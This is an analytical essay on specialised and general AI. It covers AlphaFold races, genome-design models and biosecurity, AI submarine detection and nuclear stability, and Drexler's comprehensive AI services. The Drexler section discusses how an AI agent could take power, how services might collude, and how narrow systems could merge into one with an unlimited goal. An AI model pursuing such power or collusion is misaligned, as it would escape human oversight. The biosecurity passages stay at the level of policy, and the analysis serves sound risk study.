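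AlphaFold was trained partly on its own predictions, which looks a little like self-improvement. Jumper and colleagues first trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures found by experiment. They then used it to predict about 350,000 more structures, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new copy on both sets. The new copy was considerably more accurate. But people designed the procedure, and a system that predicts protein shapes cannot do the research needed to produce its successor.

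### The 2020 contest

CASP is a protein-structure prediction contest held every two years. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, describe blind testing and independent assessment as its core. Teams receive the sequences of proteins whose new structures are still unpublished, and assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results.

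In the fourteenth round, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, scored 90.8, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's official table. Each score is a sum of z-scores over 92 protein domains. A z-score measures how many standard deviations better a prediction was than the average entry. AlphaFold 2 averaged 2.65 per domain and Baker's group averaged 0.99.

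Z-scores compare the teams only with one another. AlphaFold 2's predictions of the protein's backbone had a median error of 0.96 ångströms against the true structures, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had developed another prediction method, wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that he had not expected such accuracy until the end of the decade. AlphaFold 2 gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, whereas the leading groups had usually performed about equally well.

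### What changed in biology

After decades of experiments, researchers had structures for only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) applied AlphaFold to almost every human protein and gave confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids. DeepMind put the results in a free database, which grew to more than 200 million predicted structures in 2022.

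Biologists could then search for proteins by shape. Many gene-editing tools come from CRISPR, a defence bacteria use against viruses, and researchers usually look for new CRISPR enzymes by comparing sequences. The Innovative Genomics Institute reported that Jennifer Doudna's laboratory found previously unidentified Cas13 enzymes by combining AlphaFold 2's structures with older software.

AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's final structure but did not explain how the protein folds. It was also not built for groups of proteins that work together, or for proteins that switch between several shapes. AlQuraishi expected engineering to close most of these gaps but regarded the folding process as an open scientific problem. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, emphasises that without decades of laboratory work on protein structures, there would have been nothing to train the system on. A structure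 is only an early step towards a drug, which chemists still have to make and doctors still have to test in patients.

### How long the lead lasted

DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2's results on 30 November 2020 but disclosed little about the method, and AlQuraishi complained that its presentation "barely resembled a methods talk". Baker's group worked from what DeepMind had disclosed and in June 2021 released a preprint on RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. DeepMind published its own paper and code a month later. In 2022 an academic consortium completed OpenFold, a version that anyone could retrain and that matched the original.

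AlphaFold 3 followed on 8 May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. This time DeepMind published a paper but held back the code, offering a limited-use website instead. By September the start-up Chai Discovery had a comparable system, Chai-1, which scored 77% against AlphaFold 3's 76% on a standard test of how drug-like molecules sit in proteins. In November researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 and made its code and trained model free for any use.

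| DeepMind's system | First shown | Rivals that caught up | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold (the first version) | December 2018 | Baker's group passed it at CASP14 in 2020 | Under two years |
| AlphaFold 2 | November 2020 | RoseTTAFold came close in June 2021; OpenFold matched it in 2022 | Seven months to come close, up to two years to match |
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | Chai-1 in September 2024 | Four months |

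Public training data and the papers' detailed descriptions of the methods helped the followers. The computing was also affordable, since DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 2 in about 11 days on 128 processor cores. AlQuraishi adds that CASP14 showed everyone a solution was within reach, which nobody had known before. A laboratory that announces such a success reveals that the problem can be solved, even if it keeps its code secret.

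The lead in the table shrinks partly because DeepMind fully described AlphaFold 3 on the day it announced the model, but described AlphaFold 2 only seven months after announcing it. Still, withholding AlphaFold 3's code delayed competitors very little. Secrecy might work better for a company with private training data, such as the measurements in a drug company's archives.

A method can also stay in front after its inventor releases it. DeepMind did not enter the next CASP, in 2022, but its code was public by then, and many of the strongest teams had built on it. According to Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*, AlphaFold 2 on its default settings averaged 73 out of 100 that year, and Meta's ESMFold came second with 61.6.

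### Who took the prize

DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to turn the research into drugs. In January 2024, Isomorphic signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that paid $82.5 million upfront and could bring in almost $3 billion. Other companies have also entered the market. Open Enzyme's *Bio AI Tools* lists new commercial offerings from OpenAI and Amazon in April 2026, alongside free models that cover most of the same computational work.

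This was not a winner-takes-all race. DeepMind took nearly all the attention in 2020, and AlQuraishi admitted that AlphaFold 2 had made parts of his field's research obsolete, but the losers kept working and used the winner's results. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction, and Baker, the runner-up at CASP14, received the other half for designing new proteins. In Han's model the contest would count as a long race, with income and recognition along the way and no final prize that ends it, since thousands of drugs remain to be found after one is patented.

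### Models that write genomes

While AlphaFold predicts the shape of a given sequence, genome-design models propose new sequences. The best known is Evo, from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California. Evo resembles a language model, but it learns to predict the next letter of DNA instead of the next word. The first version, published in 2024, learned from the genomes of microbes and the viruses that infect them. Evo 2, released in February 2025, learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA across all the main branches of life.

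Evo is broader than AlphaFold because the same model can estimate the effect of a mutation, propose a gene or draft a whole genome. It is still specialised, since everything it does concerns biological sequences.

In September 2025 a team from Arc and Stanford reported the first working genomes designed by AI. They used Evo models to design new versions of a small, much-studied virus that infects bacteria and is harmless to people. They made about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of the new viruses overcame bacteria's resistance to the natural one. Such mixtures could be useful as antibiotics lose their effect. The virus has only 11 genes, so the result is a poor guide to how well the models would design the genome of a larger organism.

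Work on single proteins has also advanced. In July 2026, Doudna's team used AI to design a DNA-cutting enzyme of a type called TnpB, unlike any found in nature, according to Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena*.

### A danger that needs no general intelligence

Naudé and Dimitri treated only AGI as an existential danger. Genome-design models are a strong reason to doubt this view. Specialists fear that if a model can help produce a virus that works better against bacteria, a later one could help someone produce a disease worse than those that occur naturally. A contagious disease spreads beyond the place where it is released, so a single misuse could become a catastrophe, even if the model had no knowledge of politics, language or people.

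In 2023, the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued that language models may let more people do what experts can already do, while biological design tools may increase the worst harm an expert could cause.

Evo's developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data, and found that Evo 2 performed poorly on them. This precaution is weaker for a model that anyone can download than for one on a company's own servers, because the developers cannot supervise what users do with it. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a much lower training-compute threshold for reporting biological models than for reporting other models.

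The main reply is that turning a design into a working pathogen takes practical laboratory skill, which people learn slowly and by hand. In the early 1990s, for example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, equipment and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks caused no known casualties. The 16 working viruses also fit the argument, since specialists made them and most of their designs failed.

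General-purpose models could weaken this barrier by guiding people through the work. In April 2025 the non-profit SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% and did better than 94% of the experts.

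However, answering questions is easier than doing laboratory work. In early 2026 the research organisation Active Site reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on harmless laboratory tasks. Those with access to language models were not significantly more likely to complete the core sequence of tasks than those with only the internet, though they did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The trial is better evidence than the test because it measured what people did in the laboratory. But it used models from mid-2025, so its null result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

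Some policy specialists think general models are the greater danger. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists gathered about 80 people from government, industry and research at the US Capitol. Its account of the meeting, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), attributes biological risk to the acceleration of research as a whole "rather than any single domain-specific tool". This is consistent with Sandbrink's distinction, because the participants were mostly worried about non-experts, who need help with everything. A skilled team that lacks only a design could get it from a specialised model.

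### General models that run specialised ones

General-purpose and specialised AI systems increasingly work together. In *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Anthropic described asking two versions of its Claude models to design small proteins that attach tightly to chosen targets, as many medicines do. Claude chose where on each target the proteins should attach, ran public models for design and structure prediction, and selected the designs that two outside companies then made and tested.

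Of 1,320 designs, 354 worked, covering 14 of the 15 targets. Success rates ranged from 22% to 35%, depending on the model and set-up, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. The pharmaphorum article *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* also compares Claude with human entrants in six design contests. It notes that Claude had access to the entries for four of them but was told not to start from existing designs.

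Claude coordinated the specialised models, a job that takes experts days or weeks, but those models still did the calculations. The less capable of the two versions succeeded against TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, while the more capable one failed, so general ability did not guarantee success on each target. Anthropic thinks these skills could be misused, and in August 2026 it was still withholding protein design from general users of Claude Fable 5.

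On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a finding that depended more on a general model's breadth. It had given Claude one task, to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search ran for 21.5 hours over 949 agent sessions and produced 19 reports for people to review, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026). One report covered a long series of evenly spaced repeats, rather like those in CRISPR, which an agent had noticed while reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme.

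In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why a conventional search might have missed it. Such searches sort sequences by features people chose in advance, so they miss oddities that those features don't capture. Human experts can spot oddities but cannot read billions of sequences.

Nobody yet knows what the system does. In laboratory tests, the repeats were copied into short pieces of RNA during infection, but Anthropic's team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it can edit genes.

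Whether the finding was new is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, had kept drafts and analyses on the same systems in a private Claude account. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he told CNN Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding". Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) mentions researchers who say they have studied the same structures since 2022. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thinks it more likely that earlier knowledge and human guidance shaped the search more than the company suggests. His work is unpublished, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's.

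For an analysis of AI races, speed matters more than who made the discovery first. If the agents worked independently, they found in a day something that specialists say they had been studying for years, even if the specialists found it first. If experts steered the agents, the gain is smaller. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin leans towards the latter view. He called the agents "really good at grunt work" under expert direction and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

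### Danger and the reason to race

In biology, the conditions that make specialised AI dangerous are mostly different from those that create a reason to race. A winner-takes-all race needs a prize that the winner can keep, but in structure prediction rivals caught up within months or a couple of years. Such short leads weaken the motive to race. They also mean that the technology spreads quickly, which increases the danger of misuse, because a design tool that is fairly safe in one careful laboratory is not safe on thousands of computers.

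Ordinary competition can still make matters worse, even when no decisive advantage is at stake. A developer that leaves out dangerous data or screens its users may lose some users to one that does neither.

States are the most likely exception. A contagious weapon is a poor way to dominate the world because it can spread back to the country that used it, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, partly because officials suspected the United States was cheating. Vaccine research and weapons research use many of the same methods, so a government that sees a rival investing heavily in genome design could also suspect it of developing weapons, whatever the rival intends.

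## Finding missile submarines: a specialised system that could upset nuclear deterrence

Suspicion is even more dangerous between nuclear powers than in biology, because a nuclear state's safety depends on deterring attack with the threat of retaliation. To do this, it needs a second-strike capability, meaning enough weapons that would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. If two rivals both have this capability, neither can gain by attacking first.

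Modern weapons are accurate enough to destroy missiles in fixed silos, so nuclear states have put missiles on submarines and, in Russia and China, on trucks. A missile submarine can hide for weeks and fire at targets thousands of miles away. American submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in (Stefanick, *Undersea nuclear forces*, 2025). Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, so they stay closer to home in "bastions", waters that ships, aircraft and mines can protect.

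### What the system would do

In August 2025, engineers at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute described a system for finding submarines. According to heise online's *Only 5 percent chance of escape*, it uses sonar buoys, underwater microphones, radar, and readings of the water's temperature and salt content. Software combines these weak signals, a step called data fusion, and estimates where a submarine might be. Tracking software then predicts where the submarine will go, so that ships and aircraft know where to look next.

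None of this needs general intelligence. The software would not have to understand language or plan a war, and it would not help build better AI. It would fall in the narrow column of Morris and colleagues' grid, along with Deep Blue and AlphaFold. Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, called the AI of that time specialised but thought it could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon.

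The idea of using AI to find a rival's nuclear missiles is older than modern machine learning. In the late 1980s, an American research project tried to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to strike the Soviet Union's truck-mounted missiles. It relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules written by people. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) returned to the problem after three RAND workshops in 2017. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a leading expert on AI-generated fakes, disagreed because the rival could feed the software false signals.

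### How findable submarines are now

The Chinese engineers reported that their system could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5%, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI could cut submarines’ survival chance to 5%*. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, doubt that it would do so in practice. According to Asia Times, they argue that reaching 5% would require many connected layers of sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on the target's signature.

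Forecasts that the sea will become transparent have been around for years. ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) concluded that missile submarines' advantages were likely to evaporate. The most recent detailed study reaches the opposite conclusion. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. A longer summary of his research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, goes through the candidates:

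- Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors don't address the problems that limit detection today.
- Detection from space or by laser would need advances far beyond what looks plausible.
- AI that processes passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, is the most promising, but the published results suggest gradual improvement.

Quieter submarines counteract improvements in detection software. Stefanick writes that passive sonar's range appears to be shrinking despite better signal processing, and that nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming water is also reducing the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

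False alarms are another difficulty, because software sensitive enough to detect a submarine's faint signal will also react to other things. Suppose a navy divides 30 million square kilometres of ocean into squares of 100 square kilometres, and its software raises a false alarm in one of every thousand empty squares. Each sweep will produce about 300 false contacts and, if six submarines are at sea, at most six real ones. Aircraft or ships then have to check them all while the submarines keep moving.

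A small area of sea is easier to search than an entire ocean. A witness told the UK Parliament that NASA had once combined several sensors to see everything in a patch of coastal water, down to the seabed, but that nobody could do this across an entire ocean.

Sanchez and Stefanick make the stronger case because they work through the obstacles to detection in detail. But Sanchez can judge AI only by unclassified research, and navies keep their best results secret. His forecast also covers decades, which is a long time if AI speeds up military research.

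### Why the system would have to be nearly perfect

Suppose six submarines are at sea and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all six is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all 6 | Chance of destroying all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
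| 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

If the Chinese figure were correct and applied to every submarine in the fleet, at least one of the six would still survive about a quarter of the time. Even with a 0.99 chance of finding each submarine, the attacker would have a 6% chance of missing at least one. A single American missile submarine can carry 20 missiles with several nuclear warheads each, so the attacker would risk losing dozens of cities, and few gains would justify that risk.

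The attacker also has to find each submarine, keep track of it and sink it. To have a 99% chance of doing all three, each step must succeed about 99.7% of the time. The strikes must also be almost simultaneous, since the loss of one submarine could alert the others. Missiles on land make the task harder. If the rival also has 100 truck-mounted missiles and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them is only 37%.

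The assumption of independence is probably wrong, because a decoy that fools the software once may fool it six times. If each submarine's average chance of destruction stays at 0.9 but the whole system fails on 5% of occasions, each submarine's chance of destruction on the other 95% is about 0.947. The chance of destroying all six then rises from 0.53 to 0.69, but the chance that all six survive rises from one in a million to 5%. At the extreme, where the attack always succeeds or fails as a whole, the attacker destroys the entire fleet 90% of the time and nothing the other 10%.

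Correlation therefore makes a perfect strike more likely and a failed one much worse. The attacker also cannot learn the odds by trailing one submarine at a time, because a shared weakness might appear only when the rival uses its best countermeasure. One design flaw could likewise expose every submarine of the same class, which is a good reason for the defender to keep some weapons on land or in aircraft as well.

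### Fearon's case for the defender

In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable. He uses "AGI" to cover everything from today's machine learning to superintelligence, so his argument also applies to a specialised system for finding submarines.

Fearon can't see how AI could reliably estimate a strike's chance of success. A strike depends on thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people all working as intended. Nobody can rehearse it against a real enemy, and more intelligence would not supply the missing test data.

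The defender can multiply decoys, keep bombers in the air, bury spare weapons or choose routes at random. It could also hide weapons on the seabed or in the attacker's own country. Fearon also reports a suggestion that missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarines could not follow. Stefanick adds that the technology for finding submarines also helps protect them. A navy can install sensors and underwater drones near its own coast far more easily than off a distant enemy's, so he expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

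In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues instead that an attacker with better AI could counter each new defence faster than the defender could devise another. This weakens Fearon's case if the defence takes years to build. But some defences are quick and simple, such as sending more of the existing submarines to sea. With twelve at sea instead of six, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each one has an 11% chance of missing at least one.

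### Fear of a system that may not work

Geist and Lohn argue that a system for detecting missile submarines "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. A state that expects to lose its weapons in a crisis has a reason to fire them first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likewise warns that unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to fire.

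Russia has already reacted to this kind of fear. In November 2015 Russian television showed plans for Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a huge warhead to the American coast. Geist and Lohn regard it as a response to America's missile defence and its growing ability to target Russian weapons. They also think Russia's worry that its truck-mounted missiles were vulnerable helped push it back towards large missiles in silos. Russia would have to launch those while an attack was still under way, which leaves less time to discover a false alarm. The case is evidence that states react to capabilities they merely fear. It is weaker evidence that submarine-finding software would provoke the same response, because AI was only part of what worried Russia.

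Even a system aimed at a weaker state can alarm a stronger one. Geist and Lohn give the example of American interest in tracking the mobile missiles of minor nuclear powers, which worries Russia and China because a more advanced tracking system might one day find theirs. A false claim might also frighten a rival, at least for a while. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) raises the possibility that the Chinese announcement was a bluff.

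Fearon accepts much of this. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but that fear on both sides during an intense crisis is a more plausible danger. He also thinks efforts to restore deterrence could bring a costly arms race. He differs from the more alarmed writers mainly in thinking that the leader in AI still could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival. This is less reassuring about war than about world domination, because a decoy calms a crisis only if the state relying on it trusts it to work.

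### Could a narrow capability bring dominance?

Some writers expect narrow AI to do more than cause a dangerous crisis. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin looks for a temporary way to stop anyone from building a self-improving superintelligence, since nobody knows how to make one safe. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had earlier proposed putting a superintelligent "nanny" in charge, but Turchin objects that this would be hard to control too. The paper therefore examines how a state could use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, then use that advantage to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Turchin imagines a nuclear superpower's intelligence service taking the lead and then watching everyone who might build a dangerous system.

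Submarine detection is a poor way to reach the first of these goals. It would threaten only part of a rival's arsenal, whereas world control would require disarming or intimidating every nuclear power. Cyber operations against command systems might help, but they would add more steps that could fail. The advantage would also have to last, because policing the world's laboratories is a permanent job and rivals would soon begin to adapt. The winner's advantage can be an assumption in the formal race models, but Turchin's superpower would have to build one and keep it. These problems do not rule out dominance through some other narrow capability.

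Kaj Sotala argues in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that a few "crucial capabilities" could lead to catastrophe, and that they could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. His summary of the work, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), defines a "major strategic advantage" as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", a lower bar than being able to take over the world. How much capability this takes depends on the defences the AI meets, such as how well the world can defend itself against a biological attack.

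This describes the submarine case much better. A system that raised the chance of destroying six submarines from 0.1 to 0.5 would be useless for conquest, but it might make a frightened rival fire first. However, Sotala is mainly concerned with an AI that turns against people, and tracking software has no such aims. Here a government would hold the advantage, and its own leaders or their rivals would make the decisions that led to catastrophe.

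### AI's share of the advantage

AI would probably be essential to such a system, because no human staff could sift so many signals in time. But it would supply only part of the advantage. RAND's model of attacks on truck-mounted missiles shows how much the weapons matter. Even if software locates a truck exactly, the truck can drive away while the missile is in flight. Geist and Lohn report that an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads with a ten-minute flight time, or five 100-kiloton warheads, to be confident of destroying one launcher. Cruise missiles fired from nearby would cut the number to one or two per launcher, but the attacker would first have to get them close to the target.

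American attack submarines, which hunt other vessels, have long been the greatest threat to Russian and Chinese missile submarines. Stefanick counts 96 of them in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 but only 50 in the whole US navy in 2022. In a war, the navy would also need them to strike ships and land targets, protect supplies and gather intelligence. Better software could show each one where to search, but it would not give the navy enough of them to trail every missile submarine.

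Even Pimpale, who thinks a disarming strike could become feasible, expects it to need huge numbers of satellites and a missile defence able to stop any missiles that survived. AI would mainly help by making this equipment cheaper and faster to develop. To do that, it would have to be capable of a wide range of research and engineering, so a state that wanted to disarm its rivals might need broad AI to develop the equipment as well as narrow AI to run it.

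The dependence on equipment also gives governments something to inspect. The RAND workshop participants thought AI itself would be hard to control but the platforms carrying the sensors could be easier to monitor. Geist and Lohn suggest a verifiable agreement to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike a certain distance from mobile missiles. Inspectors could check where those weapons were without seeing the software.

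## Drexler's AI services: general ability assembled from specialised systems

A state that needs a wide range of research ability may not need a single machine that has all of it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed that AI systems with limited jobs could together come to do every intellectual task. He wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to challenge the common picture of superintelligence as one agent pursuing its own goals. His alternative, which he called comprehensive AI services, resembles the Tokyo workshop's Swiss Army knife, but he explains in far more detail how the parts would work together.

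### Covering every task

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a person or another program. Most of the services he has in mind are bounded, meaning that the system uses limited time and computing power, returns a result and stops. His main example is translation. Excellent translation might require broad knowledge, including chemistry, history and psychology, but developers who optimise a translator for quality and efficiency will get a system that applies this knowledge only to turning one text into another.

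No fixed list of services could cover tasks that nobody has thought of yet, so some services build other services. Drexler imagines a map on which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a patch. A request goes to the service whose patch it falls in. If the request falls in a gap, it goes to a slower system that trains a new service. If that system fails, the request goes to AI research services, which look for new designs, training methods and data.

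Engineers could build such a map by representing each task and each service as a long list of numbers, then matching each task with the services whose lists are most similar. The online retailer Alibaba was already using this method to match customers with products on a scale of billions.

Drexler regards the ability to keep developing new abilities as general intelligence, and says that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" means the same as "general" in AGI. On Morris and colleagues' grid, each specialised service could be in the narrow column while the whole collection was in the general one.

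### Improvement without a self-improving machine

Drexler also applies this reasoning to AI research. If AI can eventually speed up every human task, it can eventually speed up all AI research, because the research people still do by hand consists of human tasks. By 2017 researchers were already using machine learning to find better network designs and training algorithms.

Suppose one service discovers a method that halves the cost of training. Developers can use it to retrain every service, including the one that discovered it, which can then test twice as many ideas on the same budget. Progress leads to further progress without any system rewriting itself, and each released version can stay fixed while developers work on its successor.

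A collection of services can therefore speed up its own improvement even if no single service does. Drexler thought this was the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, but he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

### Why Drexler thought the danger would change

The older fear was that a single agent would improve itself, develop harmful goals and take power before anyone could stop it. Drexler thought services would give engineers more ways to prevent this. They could test a stable product before releasing it, and limit the information, memory and computing power it received. They could also use independently built systems to criticise one another's proposals. Collusion would be difficult between systems that had different knowledge and roles, and no memory of earlier dealings.

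Drexler also thought that people would have little reason to build a dangerous agent, because services could already do anything useful it could do. If somebody built one anyway, others could have used very capable services to design and install defences beforehand.

In the discussion under Shah's summary, also called *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the researcher Wei Dai asked where this period of preparation would come from. Someone in a hurry could connect the services into an agent as soon as they existed, or use them to design one. Drexler's report assumes that AGI agents, unlike services, need conceptual breakthroughs, but it also accepts that services would make AGI easier to build. Dai's objection is strong because competitors in a race would be in a hurry.

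Drexler has since moved some way towards Dai's view. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he writes that general agents may be easier to reach than people had thought and that somebody will probably build them. He never claimed that services alone would be safe. In the 2019 report he warns that services could help criminals and make products more addictive, and that such harms might arrive sooner than expected because research would speed up. In the later review he expects the main threat to come from people who use AI recklessly, maliciously or to gain power.

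### Many systems, one owner

The Tokyo participants expected a collection of narrow AIs to spread power because it would have many owners. The design does not guarantee this, since one company could own the whole collection.

Drexler says his model is compatible with either arrangement. If progress accelerates steeply and depends on proprietary tools, he thinks it could open "wide gaps between competing groups" and concentrate the strongest capabilities in a single leader. He also accepts that a large enough lead in tasks such as hacking, strategic planning or developing technology could bring a decisive strategic advantage, though an ability that looks enormous by today's standards gives no such advantage if rivals have it too.

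If ten companies each own the best system in a different field, power stays balanced as long as each needs the others. But if one also owns by far the best service for building new services, it can enter the other nine fields, and its rivals cannot easily build an equivalent. The balance that Rosa and colleagues expected would then last only if rivals could obtain similar development tools. A winner-takes-all race for those tools could start even if every product made with them was narrow.

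Shah reads Drexler as arguing only against the risk of accidents with AGI, and accepts that people might take over the world using services alone. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, describes a more gradual route. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on the way another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep one. The narrow systems then merge into one that makes decisions and acts, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

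Drexler's partial reply is that competition pushes people to hand over tactical decisions to AI, where speed matters most, but strategic decisions leave people time to compare options and judge the advice. This may be true, but it only concerns whether people stay in charge. A person with the final say over a comprehensive collection of AI services could be as powerful as the owner of an AGI.

Drexler also replies that governments can choose how to distribute the capabilities. They could concentrate them to make control easier, or divide complementary ones among several organisations that would then depend on one another. In a 2025 essay for his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, he advises against betting on victory in an AI arms race, because the uncertainties are so great that cooperation offers better security. States would still have to agree to cooperate, since the 2019 design does not produce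 cooperation by itself.

### Would a single general system work better?

Ngo also doubted that a collection of services could compete with a unified system. It is hard to make each powerful service safe, and hard to combine weaker ones into something that performs as well as a single agent. Many tasks are also hard to split into separate parts. While writing his comments, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do, so if many services need similar abilities, it may be more efficient to build those abilities once.

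Shah drew a similar lesson from the history of machine learning: in image recognition and language processing, training one system on a whole task had worked better than joining parts that engineers had designed separately. Shah expected collections of specialised systems to come first because they need less computing power, but expected unified systems to outperform them on one task after another as data and computing power grew.

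Drexler replied that putting everything in one system hides the complexity without removing it. Organic chemistry and financial management have little in common, so a system gains little from learning them together, and large organisations divide such work among specialists. Even a translation network trained as a single system learned to divide sentences among thousands of small "expert" networks.

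Later language models supported much of what Ngo and Shah had said. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Its author had got the impression from the report that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task.

Drexler acknowledges in his later review that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. He writes that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a single general system would be too complex. But he adds that "[g]enerality facilitates specialization", noting that developers still adapt these models to particular jobs, through further training and written instructions, to make them cheaper and more reliable.

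In 2025 Drexler wrote in *AI Prospects* that even being a generalist "becomes a specialized role". This is a fair description of how companies use AI, but it makes his proposal harder to test, because almost any future fits the theory if a general model counts as one more service. The 2019 version made a clearer prediction, that broad ability would come mainly from combining narrower systems, which can be checked against the record of particular fields.

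### What researchers expected in 2018

For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed AI researchers about both routes before large language models became dominant. They approached people at random at three conferences in the summer of 2018, collected 406 email addresses and received 203 responses, 164 of them complete. Of the complete responses, 119 came from two large AI conferences in Stockholm and 45 from a conference on human-level AI in Prague.

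The survey avoided the term AGI. It asked when AI would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. One set of questions was about AI systems working collectively, which the researchers linked to Drexler's model. The other was about a single broadly capable system. These are the median answers for a 50% chance, in years from 2018:

| Share of paid tasks | Many systems collectively | One broadly capable system |
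|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | Not asked |
| 90% | 25 | 32.5 |
| 99% | 50 | 50 |

The gap at 90% is weak evidence for Drexler's view. If one system could do 90% of all tasks, AI systems collectively could too, so the collective date should never be later than the single-system date. Respondents could have given these answers even if they expected a single general system to do nearly all the work. At 99%, the medians were the same.

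Respondents also estimated that AI could do 21.5% of paid tasks in 2018, and would do 40% by 2023 and 60% by 2028. The Prague group expected faster progress than the others. That conference included the annual meeting on artificial general intelligence, so its attendees may have been optimistic about AI before they chose to go.

### Mathematics: from two specialists to one general model

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary-school students six very hard problems over two days. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's problems. AlphaGeometry 2 worked on geometry. AlphaProof worked on the other problems by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one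 short of a gold medal. AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems, while students have four and a half hours for each set of three.

A year later, an advanced version of Google's general-purpose Gemini model solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. An experimental general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI got the same score. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. This matches Shah's prediction that a combination of specialised parts would lead first and a unified system would then overtake it.

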